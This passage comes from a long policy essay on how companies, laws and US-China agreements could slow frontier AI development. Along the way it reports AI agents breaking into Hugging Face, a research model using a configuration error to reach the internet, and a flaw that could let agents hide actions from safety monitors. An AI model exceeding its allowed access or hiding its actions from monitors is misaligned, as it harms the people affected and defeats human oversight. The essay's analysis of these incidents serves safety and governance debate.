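- It does not systematically put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It does not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

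None of the four rules passes every test. A pause keeps existing AI available but sacrifices a lot if the danger never appears. The age rule sacrifices the least. A risk ceiling targets the danger most precisely but is also the easiest to abuse. All four put a cautious country at some disadvantage if its rivals don't follow, though the disadvantage is smaller if the argument about China is right.

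Most of IFP's 23 recommendations concern other matters, such as electricity supply and biosecurity. A few would add information that chip controls can't provide. A register of chips shows how much compute a company has, but not what its AI systems are doing with it.

One proposal is a federal law on AI research inside companies, with incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Another would give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside the companies. The $84 million is under 5 per cent of the $1.9 billion estimated earlier for a single leading training run. CAISI would also write guidelines in advance on risk thresholds and how to move resources once a company crossed one.

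IFP also wants government and industry to form a consortium that would build a data centre whose work outsiders can verify. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on such technology. Without this technology, an international agreement might have to stop AI development instead of slowing it, because inspectors could not permit some research and forbid the rest. BIS would meanwhile use manufacturers' sales records to keep a register of AI chips.

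A plan that waits for a threshold works only if people recognise the threshold in time. AI Futures Project fears that companies may pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that AI can replace programmers. Its members disagree about whether to impose strict limits today, but all favour trying a mild version now, such as a safety share of 5 to 20 per cent. A trial would give auditors practice and would do little harm if IFP's doubts proved right.

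### What companies did of their own accord

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is partly reasonable, because a company that stops alone is soon overtaken. But the change shows that a pledge does little to bind a company that can revise it.

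OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold while smaller runs continued. OpenAI now requires continuous monitoring of its strongest models when they use tools in training and tests. Staff are expected to halt the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

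Monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute used to run the models it covers. A company whose compute grew fivefold a year would make that up in about six weeks, so safeguards of this kind hardly slow development.

OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI had decided for itself when it was safe to continue. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, described weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs. OpenAI's *Managing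 frontier AI risk*, published in November, presents such pauses, and the decision to hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, as the company's way of pacing itself.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps to extend restraint beyond individual companies: evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies on the pace of development, and cooperation among governments. Anthropic committed only to the first, which OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), but none of them specified what that pace should be.

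At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he attributed the delay to the need for stronger safeguards, not to an incident. Dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 others were following. Smaller research continued, which Amodei admitted would make up for part of the delay. He promised a longer delay if security was not good enough by January.

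This is a more substantial step than an open letter, and Anthropic took it within two weeks of listing its shares. But a single delay moves the next model back by six weeks and doesn't change the rate of progress after that. Amodei now says that voluntary measures are not enough and wants a federal law requiring risk assessments before each new training run, testing and embedded evaluators. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

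The US government has so far preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

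The companies have since agreed under the accord to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the January date. An auditor the company chooses and pays has some reason to be lenient. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the terms binding, but the current terms do not limit training or its pace.

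| Action in 2026 | What it bound anyone to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's old promise to pause | Nothing, once Anthropic had rewritten its policy |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing; employees made a request to the government |
| OpenAI's two training pauses | OpenAI stopped some work until it chose to resume |
| Amodei's three steps | Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators |
| White House Accord | No legal duty; companies accepted target dates for controls and audits |
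| Anthropic's delay | Anthropic postponed one training stage, at its own discretion |

### Agreements between competitors

Companies would find it easier to hold back if they did so together. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme for this. When a model failed a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would pause the relevant research and notify the others, who would pause theirs. They would resume only after they had studied the danger and met a safety standard. The companies could coordinate informally, by contract or through a shared auditor, or a government could require them to pause.

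Without such a law, companies that agree to slow down may be violating American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they supply, even if each would be free to restrict it alone. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a waiver from the US government so that companies can coordinate, and that Europe has no authority to ask for one.

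Companies already face this risk. Nine days after the laboratories endorsed a slower pace, news appeared of a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, of illegally agreeing to slow down. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the alleged victims include paying subscribers. A signed contract to pause would be an agreement, which the public statements by four chief executives may not be.

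In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies that may legally discuss how fast to release products could also keep prices high and newcomers out.

A narrow antitrust exemption would reduce that danger. IFP wants courts to promptly dismiss suits against companies for sharing information about attempts to copy American models, if the sharing falls within a defined safe harbour. The current bill offers only a defence that a company could raise after expensive litigation. An exemption for pausing could work the way IFP proposes if it covered only named dangerous abilities, expired on a set date, and let officials attend the companies' meetings. But a direct legal order to pause would avoid the antitrust problem altogether, because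 the companies would not need to agree with one another.

### What the laws compel

Most American laws on frontier AI require companies to disclose information. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require them to publish safety frameworks that also cover models used internally. Neither law requires specific disclosures about automated research, and IFP points out that neither would have made OpenAI reveal the break-in at Hugging Face.

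Bills in Congress would fill some of this gap. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and regularly send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model showed that it could greatly speed up AI research. The government would then know when a company was approaching the kind of threshold IFP has in mind, but the reporting duty would not require the company to stop there.

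Illinois has taken up outside audits in SB 315. An audit can expose a company that ignores its own safety framework, but it doesn't slow a company that follows a framework permitting rapid development. Audits therefore slow AI development only if the law also sets requirements for the framework's contents or gives someone the power to act on a bad result.

The federal government's early access to new models delays their release slightly. Under an executive order of June 2026, the government gets access to a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). During the wait, the developer continues to train its next model and use the finished one in its own research.

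The European Union has stronger powers. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, less than the estimated cost of one leading training run. These powers don't directly stop training in California, and a model that a company uses only for its own research may fall outside them.

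Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a blunter measure, a national moratorium on new AI data centres until Congress has passed safeguards. A moratorium is easy to enforce because nobody can hide a large building site, and inspectors need not see any company's secrets. But it would slow AI development without stopping it, because companies could put newer chips into existing buildings, build abroad, or shift compute from serving customers to training. Even if the moratorium froze training compute completely, progress would continue at about 41 per cent of its previous pace if methods kept improving threefold a year, by the earlier arithmetic.

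IFP considers a ban on data centres draconian because it would also hold back harmless uses of AI, and prefers guaranteed benefits for host communities. But a supermajority of Americans in a Gallup poll opposed an AI data centre in their area, and restrictions are spreading. Fourteen states are considering moratoria, New York has paused permits for the largest new sites, and Texas has halted new grid approvals until it completes an audit. Many residents may care more about electricity bills than superintelligence, so a company that pays those bills could win them over without making its models any safer.

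| Measure | Slows, stops or reveals |
|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Reveals safety plans and some incidents |
| Reporting duties in the federal bills | Would reveal more about models used internally |
| Illinois audits | Reveals whether companies keep to their plans |
| Early government access | Delays release by up to 30 days |
| EU powers | Reveals risks; can stop sales in Europe |
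| Data-centre moratorium | Would slow development by limiting compute |

### Licensing and liability

A licensing law would require a company to get permission before starting a large training run, and the regulator could refuse. This is the legal form of Carlsmith's green-lighting. Licensing is the most direct way to stop a dangerous model before it exists, and chip controls would support it, because a cloud company could refuse to run an unlicensed job. However, the regulator would need a credible safety test, and large companies could afford the application more easily than small ones.

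Making developers liable for the harm their models cause would give them a financial reason to delay a model they thought dangerous. This incentive is weakest for the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A company with assets of $1 trillion would pay at most a tenth of the cost of a $10 trillion disaster. Victims may also choose not to sue. One commenter on AI Futures Project's post thought a lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in was unlikely because Hugging Face had agreed to a takeover by Nvidia.

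The same reader favoured compulsory insurance and mentioned a proposal for a mutual insurer, owned by the AI companies, that would also enforce safety standards. Each company would then have a financial reason to watch the others. But the insurer would have no past claims to help it price the risk of a catastrophe, and its owners would all benefit from low premiums.

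## Getting rival states to agree and to comply

The AI Futures Project estimates that rules binding only American companies would gain at most a year of delay, because China would then catch up. A longer delay needs both governments to hold back, and each must have reason to expect that the other will. Whether a government gains by cheating depends on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is and how much it dislikes the prospect of a world run by its rival, so cooperation may not be as hopeless as many people assume.

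### When holding back pays

In a simple example from Carlsmith, the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence alone and 60 per cent if your rival builds it. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10 per cent, and the resulting world order is a compromise between the two countries.

In the table, a world shaped by your country is worth 1, a world shaped by the rival v, the shared world (1 + v)/2, and extinction 0. Carlsmith leaves open what happens if both rush, so the table is based on the assumption that each then has an even chance of finishing first. It shows the value to your country, with the result for v = 0.5 after each formula.

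| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.45(1 + v), or 0.675 | 0.4v, or 0.2 |
| You rush | 0.5, or 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.2v, or 0.35 |

You do better by holding back if the rival holds back, as long as v is above about 0.11, and by rushing if the rival rushes.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each goes after the stag only if he expects the other to come. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating, whatever the other does. Carlsmith's example becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when v is below 0.11, meaning a government considers a world run by its rival hardly better than extinction.

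The difference matters because a stag hunt needs less enforcement. Neither side has to punish cheating if each is confident the other won't cheat. In the example, you should hold back if the chance that your rival will too is above (0.25 − 0.2v) / (0.2 + 0.25v). This threshold is 23 per cent at v = 0.8, 46 per cent at v = 0.5, and 84 per cent at v = 0.2. Inspections therefore help most between governments that strongly dislike each other but would still rather live under the other than die.

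Carlsmith also points out that pessimism can be self-fulfilling. If American officials keep saying that China will certainly cheat, Chinese officials have more reason to expect the United States to rush, and so more reason to rush themselves.

The game may even be easier than a stag hunt, because two hurried projects could fail in different ways and make extinction more likely than one would. If the risk were 80 per cent when both countries rushed, then at v = 0.5 a country whose rival was rushing would get only 0.15 from rushing too, compared with 0.2 from holding back. Both countries would then hold back without any agreement.

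### A player who doesn't believe in the risk

All of this fails if one government thinks that superintelligence is safe. That government values rushing alone at 1 and the shared world at only 0.75 at v = 0.5. If its rival rushes, joining the race gives it an even chance of the better outcome. It therefore rushes whatever its rival does. It also has no reason to want an agreement, since mutual restraint is worth no more to it than an even race, and if it is ahead, it expects to do better by racing.

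A government need not dismiss the risk entirely to prefer rushing. Suppose it puts the risk of its own rush at 10 per cent and thinks mutual restraint would cut it to 2 per cent, the same fivefold reduction as in Carlsmith's example. Holding back then beats rushing only if v is above 0.84. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act, but in this model it is enough only for a government that minds its rival's victory very little.

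The model is crude because it ignores that a government that rushed might not get the world order it wanted, and that one that cared about future generations might assign extinction a value far below 0. Including either possibility would strengthen the case for restraint. Still, the calculation suggests that evidence of danger and some reassurance about how the winner would treat the loser could support an agreement as much as better inspections would.

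Both the United States and China have skeptics. Semafor reported that supporters of faster AI development dismissed the premise of Plan A as soon as it came out. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Such doubt is less harmful to an agreement than it looks, because someone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon gives up little by promising not to build it, though he also won't pay much for inspections.

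### When knowing more makes a race worse

Governments often begin arms control by telling each other more about what they have. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gives a reason for caution about this, using a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and its s is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. The variable e measures enmity between teams, and at e = 1 a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

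Suppose two teams both know which is ahead and by how much, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. This is worth doing if s − Δ is more than (1 − e)s, the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. A leader with a large lead can be fully safe, but if the teams are level, neither can maintain any safety without being undercut.

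If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, assuming that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum. If both teams know both capabilities, the average lead is a third, so the average safety level is also a third and the chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent. The risk is higher because teams that know they are close take fewer precautions than teams that don't know where they stand.

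The teams in the model can't agree to stop, so this result isn't an argument against inspections, but it does suggest that governments should be careful about the order in which they disclose information. Disclosing the location of data centres helps a rival verify a limit. Detailed test results for unreleased models mostly show how close the race is, so they are better withheld until there is a limit to enforce.

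The result for evenly matched teams is also a problem for Plan A, which lets companies in many countries catch up with the frontier. If the agreement then collapsed, the race would resume between nearly equal competitors.

### What a country gives up by pausing alone

Scher and colleagues' estimate of the American lead, six months, is the oldest and shortest of those given earlier. More recently, the US government's testing centre estimated eight months, and the AI Futures Project estimated about a year.

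A unilateral American pause would therefore do the United States little harm for the first few months and a great deal after about a year. Once China had taken the lead, the United States would be in the top right cell of the table above, which is the worst of the four outcomes and is worth 0.2 at v = 0.5.

A pause would also take away something the United States could bargain with. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that an enforced tie would suit China because China is behind. The United States could therefore offer to give up its lead in exchange for inspections, but not if it had already used up the lead by pausing. A pause of a month or two, however, would use up only a fraction of the lead, and in a stag hunt it would be a credible sign that the United States was willing to cooperate.

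A joint pause would last longer, but other actors would eventually catch up. Carlsmith calculates that if the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, an outsider with a tenth of the leaders' compute would match the paused leaders in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would do so in about four and a half years.

### Terms that each side could accept

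The United States and China would want different kinds of restraint. The United States would prefer to freeze everyone at their current level, which would preserve its lead. China would have little reason to sign that unless it feared the technology itself or expected to fall further behind without a deal. Plan A would instead give China parity with the United States, which American critics would call a surrender.

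Rival states would find it harder to jointly adopt restraint that allows further progress than a simple ban. Within one country, a company can show its safety evidence to a regulator that doesn't compete with it. Carlsmith doubts that an international body could play this role, because the US government would assume that any Chinese official who saw an American company's methods would pass them to China, where they would help any secret project. Sharing everything, as Plan A proposes, removes this problem but also the leader's advantage. Carlsmith expects national security officials to find this very hard to accept.

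Other countries would have demands too. MIRI expects that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly all of them by offering security and access to AI, backed by sanctions. Plan A makes a similar prediction, that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy". Friedman objects that this assumes away much of the politics, and he is probably right. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control parts of the chip supply chain, and they would bargain for exemptions, technology and security guarantees. Either agreement would then take longer to negotiate and require more concessions. But these countries have much less reason to wreck an agreement than a government that thinks it could win the race.

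### How much warning an agreement gives

Even a government that signs an agreement in good faith may later change its mind or get a new leader. Breakout time is how long the other parties would then have to respond before it gained what the agreement was meant to prevent. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used breakout time as its central measure. Its limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium were meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

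For AI, breakout time depends mainly on how many chips the country has when it leaves the agreement. The table assumes, as before, that today's leading run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP and that chips work at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The last column is for a run 100 times as large, in case the danger begins at that scale.

| H100-equivalents | Run at today's frontier | Run 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|
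| 100,000 | 5 months | 40 years |
| 2 million (roughly China at the end of 2025) | 7 days | 2 years |
| 22 million (roughly the world at the end of 2025) | 16 hours | 2 months |

No country could put all its chips on one run immediately, so the true times would be longer. Secret research done beforehand would shorten them. If efficiency tripled each year, three years of progress would make methods 27 times as efficient and cut China's two years to about four weeks.

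An agreement gives useful warning only if breakout takes longer than the other countries need to notice, decide and act. Under MIRI's draft agreement, a country accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council then orders a challenge inspection, the country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. This can take up to six days, plus the time the council needs to decide.

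The weak point is that the council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus. Its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations and act on what they find. But if a country vetoed an inspection, its accuser would have to choose between doing nothing and using sanctions or force.

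Leaving the agreement openly would be slower, because a country must give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment during that time. If it complied, it would have to rebuild its AI industry before it could do anything dangerous. But a country that wanted to leave to build superintelligence would have a strong reason not to comply, so the requirement works only if the other countries can enforce it.

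### From sanctions to force

Under MIRI's draft, the council can demand extra monitoring, make a violator hand over hardware, or call for sanctions. If trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council don't work, or there is no time for them, any member may take "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

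Under the draft, such attacks must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publicly state which facilities it is targeting and what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, and the council reviews each attack afterwards.

Scher and colleagues cite the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. It included UN sanctions, the Stuxnet cyberattack that destroyed centrifuges, and Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025. They also cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Neither country had nuclear weapons. A promise not to retaliate is believable from a small country that couldn't retaliate anyway, but much less so from China or the United States.

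Mistaken attacks are another danger. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. MIRI's draft would allow an attack based on "credible evidence", and evidence about a hidden data centre is likely to be worse than evidence about a missile site. A council review after the strike would come too late to prevent a mistake.

For these reasons, the draft's threat of force is useful mostly against smaller states and companies outside the agreement. Between the two leading powers, it would be safer to make cheating difficult in advance. MIRI mentions several ways to do this but leaves them out of its draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's large clusters, or chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Either method would let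 a country cut off another's chips without a military strike.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

AI Futures Project builds this kind of vulnerability into Plan A. American companies would put their new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of the Chinese army, and Chinese companies would put theirs in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they received regular encrypted messages from the rival power. If one side broke the deal, the other would cut off the messages and destroy or seize the data centres.

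The threat has to be one that can be carried out very quickly, because Plan A lets compute keep growing while the deal limits better methods. In Forethought's calculation, total compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The plan's designers estimate that each tenfold increase makes a runaway improvement in AI about five times as fast. If that is right and the deal failed, a runaway improvement that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Methods that companies had published but governments had banned would make it faster still, since a defector could use them at once.

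Forethought worries most that nobody would carry out the threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops the United States from attacking Russia. Here, the same fear would protect the cheater. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own in return, whereas both countries would keep theirs if China did nothing.

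Destroying the data centres wouldn't be enough, either. The other side would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and the robots that could build new ones, or the cheater could soon rebuild the data centres. By the 2030s, in the plan's own scenario, those factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. A president would have to order their destruction within days, based on an inspector's report.

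China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the scenario, it has about 20 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35 per cent. Some chips are stored out of reach, and most of those are American. If the two countries destroyed each other's remaining chips, China would have about a tenth as much compute as the United States instead of about half. A Chinese leader who expected a race to follow would be foolish to start it from that position.

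The threat is believable only if both governments remain convinced that an uncontrolled race could kill everyone, but governments with that conviction would be unlikely to cheat anyway. The arrangement is weakest when the world would need it most, which is when a new leader doubts the danger.

To repair the plan, Forethought suggests that neither power be allowed to station troops near its own data centres, and that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without waiting for human approval. Automation would solve the problem of hesitation, but a false alarm would then destroy much of the world economy. Mongolia and Canada might also refuse to host targets, though Plan A would pay them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of AI Futures Project's proposal, adds that the plan describes the stalemate in detail but contains almost nothing about how the two sides would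 make decisions together.

The simplest fix is to build fewer chips in the first place, so that there are fewer to destroy. Forethought leans towards stopping the construction of data centres and chip factories at first, and letting AI improve slowly through better methods. If that went badly, governments could add chips later, but they would find it very hard to get rid of chips already built. Better methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, but this still seems the safer way to begin because breakout time would shrink much more slowly.

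### Deterrence without an agreement

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that rival states already restrain each other without a signed agreement. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, describes a situation of "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which any state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and strike data centres as a last resort.

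They consider this stable because large AI projects are easy to find and damage, and because no great power would quietly let another gain control over it. They think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the abilities it would ban, and because each side would expect the other to cheat without verification and some threat of force.

Unlike the arguments for mutual restraint, a threat of sabotage also works on a government that doesn't believe in the danger. In the earlier example, a disbeliever values a successful rush at 1 and the shared world at 0.75. If a failed rush would leave it in a world run by its rival, which it values at 0.5, it will hold back once the chance of successful sabotage is above one half.

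Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims and estimates each one.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence first | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

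Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that sabotage slows AI in the way Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The same figures give a 17 per cent chance that China does serious damage and the United States doesn't back down. War would not be certain in those cases, but it would be much more likely than in the others. A policy with such odds is hard to recommend unless the alternative is very dangerous.

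The main source of instability is that nobody knows how far an AI project can go before a rival attacks it. A nuclear attack is a single event, but an AI project becomes more threatening gradually, so the United States could keep taking steps that were each too small to fight over. Delaney answers that vague threats sometimes work. For example, Russia is more careful because it doesn't know exactly which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down its aircraft. China could also show where its limits were by starting with small attacks. But a small cyberattack on an American data centre could equally persuade the United States to move its training underground or spread it over many sites, and then only larger attacks would work.

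Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with other measures against dangerous AI. Delaney notes that people who favour it should want data centres in remote places and shouldn't want companies to reach the highest level of security, so that rivals can see what is going on and interfere without missiles. But weaker security would also make it easier for rivals to steal model weights and so obtain dangerous models of their own.

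Sabotage is better seen as a reason to negotiate than as a replacement for an agreement. Delaney expects that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI, and that each side would still need verification to be sure the other wasn't preparing a secret project.

### What earlier treaties suggest

People who argue about an AI treaty usually cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. It allows five countries to have nuclear weapons for the time being and forbids all other members from having them.

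Critics of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty point to North Korea, which joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions did not make it give up the bomb. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors discovered its scale only after the 1991 Gulf War. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament but still have thousands of warheads.

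Defenders of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty answer that only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty. Inspectors gained wider powers in 1997 because of what they had missed in Iraq. American alliances and the cost of building a bomb also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

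The Non-Proliferation Treaty's record of four new nuclear powers in half a century can fairly be read as a success or a failure. A similar record for AI would be a great success if the aim is to slow the spread of dangerous systems, but a failure if a single superintelligence anywhere would be fatal. Most of the treaty's members also only had to give up weapons they didn't have, whereas an AI treaty would require the two leading states to stop first.

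The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is closer to that case. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles, destroyed nearly 2,700 of them within four years, and kept inspectors outside each other's missile factories until 2001. By the American account, Russia began testing a forbidden missile some years after the inspectors left. The United States withdrew in 2019. The two hostile powers had kept to the treaty's main terms for about two decades, longer than most people expect an AI pause to last.

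The Iran agreement failed for a different reason, a change of government in the United States. Verification was good, and inspectors kept reporting that Iran was complying, but the new president withdrew in 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits the next year.

The treaty with the best record is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, an environmental agreement under which countries phased out nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has joined. The protocol restricts trade with non-members and pays poorer countries to comply. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned chemical were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

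AI chips resemble those chemicals in a helpful way: only a few companies make them, and a trade ban can hurt any country that stays outside the agreement. Manufacturers of the chemicals also had substitutes to sell, and today's AI models might serve as a substitute for more dangerous ones. But scientists could detect cheating on the chemicals by sampling the air, and no similar method exists for detecting a secret training run.

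Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the fact that AI could greatly increase a country's power, which all these comparisons must take into account. Nobody expected refrigerator chemicals to make one country dominant. The closer an AI treaty comes to banning something that could, the more it will resemble the nuclear cases.

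### The talks so far and the first steps

The United States and China have talked about AI since 2024. Officials met in Geneva that year, and the two presidents later agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". As announced, these arrangements let the governments talk but don't limit AI training. In November the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, which is unlikely to have helped the talks.

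MIRI describes one way to get from talks like these to a treaty. In the first stage, the two leaders would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Their governments would start tracking chips, publish limited figures and fund research on verification. In the second, senior officials would have secure lines to each other. The governments would exchange confidential reports each year on their most important AI systems, including where the data centres are, and would announce large training runs in advance. They would wait until the third stage to negotiate limits and try out inspections of each other's sites.

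The incident channel belongs mostly to the second stage, so the governments have skipped part of the first. That does little harm, because a promise about cyberattacks is hard to check, and a working line between officials could keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, and a similar break-in at a Chinese company might have looked like an American operation.

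The most useful next request would be a confidential exchange of data-centre locations and chip numbers. Each government already knows a good deal about the other's large sites, so the exchange would reveal little, and even a false declaration would be informative. The governments could then give each other advance notice of large training runs. Each might also let the other's inspectors practise at one ordinary data centre that held no secret models. If they couldn't agree on that, they would have learned, without giving up much, that a treaty was not possible for now.

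Governments can also avoid making a later agreement harder. Scher and colleagues ask them not to build covert data centres and to keep the chip supply chain in a few countries. Governments can take both steps without trusting their rivals and before deciding whether they want a treaty.

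## Using the delay and ending it safely

Even if both governments kept an agreement for ten years, they would only postpone the danger unless people used that time to reduce it. The essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that supporters of a slowdown have never explained how it would lead to more care or better decisions. It makes one exception, for MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's plan to wait for advances in human intelligence.

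This criticism of a bare halt is fair, because a company barred from training a larger model has no new reason to study safety and might move its engineers to cheaper products. But some useful work takes years, however careful people are. Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A's decade as time for solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. The value of a delay depends on how much such work gains from extra years.

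### Safety research by people and by AI systems

Carlsmith calls human alignment researchers scarce and slow, so a pause that relies on them has to be long if alignment is hard. A thousand researchers working for five years do 5,000 years of work. AI systems that did the work of 100,000 researchers would do as much in under three weeks.

Extra years let researchers repeat each other's experiments and find out which methods fail, and the knowledge they gain is rarely lost. But time alone doesn't give them the stronger systems they most need to study, and MIRI's proposed halt would forbid building those systems.

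If AI systems do much of the research, the rules must leave them enough chips and allow models capable enough to do it. MIRI thinks relying on AI systems for this would be reckless. Scher and colleagues argue that the first AI systems with human-level ability may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, and that stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. The systems would also have to be trustworthy already, or at least controllable enough to do useful work even when it conflicts with their own aims.

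Zvi quotes a further objection from Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects people and AI systems working together to settle on wrong answers. Soares thinks the honest answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods. He also thinks people who had come that far would be unlikely to listen.

The difficulty with automated research is mostly in checking it. An AI system can produce more research in a day than a person can read in a year. People can check some of it against known answers, for instance by planting a fault in a model and asking the AI to find it, but there is no known answer to whether a method will still work on a system smarter than any that exists. A delay gives people time to read and test the work, so automated research would probably make the pause that safety requires shorter, but still years long.

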